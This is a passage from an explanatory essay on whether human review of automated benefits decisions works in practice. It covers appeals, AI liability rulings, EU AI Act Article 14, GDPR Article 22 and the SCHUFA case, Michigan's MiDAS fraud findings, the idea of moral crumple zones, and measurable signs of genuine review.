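Answering for a decision means explaining it and, if it was wrong, correcting it and bearing the consequences. Software can't bear consequences because it has no job or money to lose. But an official can answer for a system without reading every case, much as a chief pharmacist answers for prescriptions that other people dispense. This is a reason for the benefits office to put a named person in charge of the system, with the power to change or withdraw it, but not to carry out 100,000 reviews that make the decisions worse.

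Letting claimants contest decisions requires a person only after they object. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 3,000 people whose decisions were right, and that appeal officers judge 90% of these cases correctly. They correct 900 errors and create 300, which leaves 1,400 wrong decisions, compared with 2,000 from the AI system alone and 3,000 with routine review. Appeal officers can do better than the caseworkers because claimants tell them things that were not in the file. But appeals don't help the 1,000 people with wrong decisions who never object. On YouTube, uploaders dispute only about one in 200 copyright claims, and people who are ill or struggle with official letters may also be slow to object.

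Discretion matters when a rule fits a case badly. If a claimant missed a deadline because she was in a coma, a system that applies the deadline strictly will refuse her, and a test based on the same rule will count the refusal as correct. This is partly an argument about accuracy, because a better system might recommend an exception, but someone still needs the authority to grant it. The office could send such cases to an official and leave the rest to the system, though two officials may treat the same hardship differently.

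Public acceptance of automated decisions depends on the stakes. Many defendants would object to a prison sentence from software, even if the software were consistent, while few drivers care who calculates a parking fine. Acceptance also depends on what people believe about the review. Claimants may accept a refusal because they think a caseworker read their file. If the caseworker only glanced at it for ten seconds, the office is relying on a misunderstanding.

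Naito considers the objection that nominal review, in which a person approves outputs without really examining them, is acceptable if AI errs less than people do. He answers, as before, that growing volume can cancel out a lower error rate. That is a good reason to limit volume or improve the checks, but it does not support nominal review, which prevents almost no failures at any volume.

### Liability for false AI statements

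A court or tribunal can also hold a company responsible for its AI system's output, whether or not anyone reviewed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A Munich court has since treated AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) calls the judgment ground-breaking and notes that there are still few rulings on such questions. Google is challenging the decision (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability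 For False AI-Generated Claims*). If it stands, the same reasoning could apply to other AI services that answer questions.

Liability leaves the company free to reduce errors in whatever way works best, including with a technical fix. The company's incentive to do so depends on the share of victims who recover their losses. If a false statement does $10,000 of harm and one victim in 20 recovers that amount, the company expects to pay $500 per error. If its review rule then sets the cost of an error at $500 instead of $10,000, the company will skip many reviews that would have been worthwhile for the public.

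### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight in advance rather than relying on lawsuits. Its strictest rules for permitted systems cover "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with the 2026 amendments, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table applies its main requirements to the benefits office.

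| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Notice that refusals in one district have doubled |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a recommended refusal may make refusing seem right |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "80%" is the chance of fraud or the system's confidence in its answer |
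| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Grant a claim that the system refused |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt all refusals while engineers investigate |

The duty is to enable people to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. Even if a developer provided a warning about automation bias and an override button, reviewers could still follow wrong suggestions, as radiologists did in the mammogram experiment. Naito argues that such rules assume reviewers have enough capacity, however much output they have to approve.

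The requirements are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

None of these duties applies yet. Many were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a private employer could use an older hiring system for years without meeting Article 14. Older systems intended for public authorities,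 such as benefits offices, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Developers who follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared. Developers and regulators still have no official standard for judging whether human oversight is good enough.

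The amending law also weakened a duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. This could matter for oversight, which relies on reviewers having enough "AI literacy, training and authority", according to specialists quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

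### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Even when a contract or consent justifies the decision, the person can obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome.

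The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, and the Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) made it harder to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

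The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant had a low score. The Court of Justice therefore held that the banks drew "strongly" on the score and that producing it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said it had made no decision, and banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if no affected person complains.

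Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. If loan officers examined other evidence and accepted 400 of every 1,000 low-scoring applicants, the result might differ. The judgment gives no numerical threshold. The Court also did not consider an office whose employees approve nearly everything its own software recommends, though similar reasoning could apply there.

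Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act is more explicit than EU law about what counts as human involvement, but it also allows solely automated decisions more widely, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

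The EU may loosen its own rule. The Commission has proposed moving away from the general ban, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. The member states will next negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and the existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

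### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency shows that "some" human involvement can guarantee little. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, software that searched for fraud by comparing claimants' records with their employers' records. People the agency found guilty of fraud had to repay their benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results of the agency's later review of its fraud findings.

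| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

The error rate was much lower when people took part, but the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the figures do not show how much of the difference was due to human involvement. Even with that involvement, nearly half of the findings were wrong.

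The right to object also failed to protect many claimants. The agency sent questions to online accounts that people often no longer checked, and the software could treat a lack of response as grounds for finding fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of current AI. It is better evidence about institutions, because the agency made thousands of false accusations despite having staff involved and a procedure for objections.

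### Green's critique

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted solely automated decisions, some left the final decision to an official's discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green argues that these policies assume people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes, while evidence suggests they often cannot.

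He also objects that an oversight rule can make a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency might struggle to defend software that is usually wrong, but both the agency and the company that sold the software can point to the official who approves each decision. On this view, the rule can do harm even if reviewers catch some errors, because it helps the agency adopt a system it should have rejected.

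Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process before an agency could adopt the algorithm.

The benefits office could gather such evidence by testing its AI system with and without caseworkers on claims whose right answers it already knows. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 3%, it would need about 3,800 claims in each group. That is a lot of work, but much less than reviewing 100,000 claims every year to no benefit.

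In the READY method, Chatrath and colleagues take a similar approach. An agent qualifies only if at least one available rule for human review meets the reliability target, so an organisation may learn that it should not use the agent at all. But they assumed the reviewers' accuracy, which is what Green most wants agencies to prove.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

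One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had acted on misleading information.

Blame is harder to divide when the person had some control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about operators' tendency to stop paying attention. The driver could have braked, so she bore some blame, but Uber had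 given her the kind of monitoring job that people have been known to do badly since Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s.

A caseworker who must approve 400 decisions in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. If a file takes five minutes to read, her signature gives an injured claimant someone to blame but no real protection. Holding a person responsible is fair only if they have the time, information and power to decide differently.

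### Replies from defenders of oversight

Supporters of oversight duties reply that nobody should expect human review to work alone. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which include risk management, data governance, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. The law therefore doesn't rely on people to catch every error, but an agency could still use its reviewers to excuse a bad system, which is Green's concern.

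Critics may also be judging reviewers by only one of their tasks. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles a person may have, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of those affected and slowing a process down. They argue that lawmakers should specify the role and give the person what it requires. An appeal officer needs time to listen and power to reverse the decision, whereas an engineer who watches for faults needs good data and a way to stop the system. Their argument is a good defence of well-designed oversight, but it counts against any rule that merely requires a person to be present.

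Abolishing a weak duty of human review could leave people with less protection. In Michigan, the findings that software made alone were the worst. Requiring proof before adoption, as Green proposes, could also preserve human-only decisions whose error rate nobody has measured. That is a reason to test the existing process too. Current caseworkers may be making more mistakes than the new system would, or more than its critics assume.

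### Signs of real review

An inspector, or the organisation itself, can look for signs that review is more than a formality.

| Sign | What to examine | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Compare the time spent on each file with the time a careful reading takes. | Too little time shows that nobody read the file, but enough time does not show that anyone did. |
| Override rate | Count how often reviewers change the system's decision. | A low rate may mean a good system or inattentive reviewers. |
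| Authority to stop | Check whether reviewers can halt the system without a manager's permission, and run a drill. | Reviewers may have the power on paper but expect trouble if they use it. |
| Results on seeded errors | Plant known errors among real cases and count how many reviewers catch. | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. |
| Protection from retaliation | Compare the pay, appraisals and workload of reviewers who often object with those of their colleagues. | An absence of complaints may mean that people are afraid to complain. |

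The override rate is the easiest of these to collect and to misread. In each of the three offices below, reviewers check 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and change 100 of them, an override rate of 1%.

| | Good system, careful reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers | Excellent system, meddling reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 90 | 90 | 5 |
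| Right decisions spoiled | 10 | 10 | 95 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 920 | 100 |

Planted errors distinguish the careful reviewers from the inattentive ones. If each office planted 100 errors like the real ones, the careful reviewers would catch about 90 and the inattentive ones about nine. To identify the meddling reviewers, someone would have to recheck a sample of the overrides, 95% of which would be mistakes.

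A target for overrides would make matters worse. After the SCHUFA ruling, a company might want its employees to disagree with the software more often so that their involvement looks real. If the office with the good system told its reviewers to change 5% of decisions, they would change 500. Only 100 decisions were wrong, so at least 400 of those changes would make a correct decision wrong.
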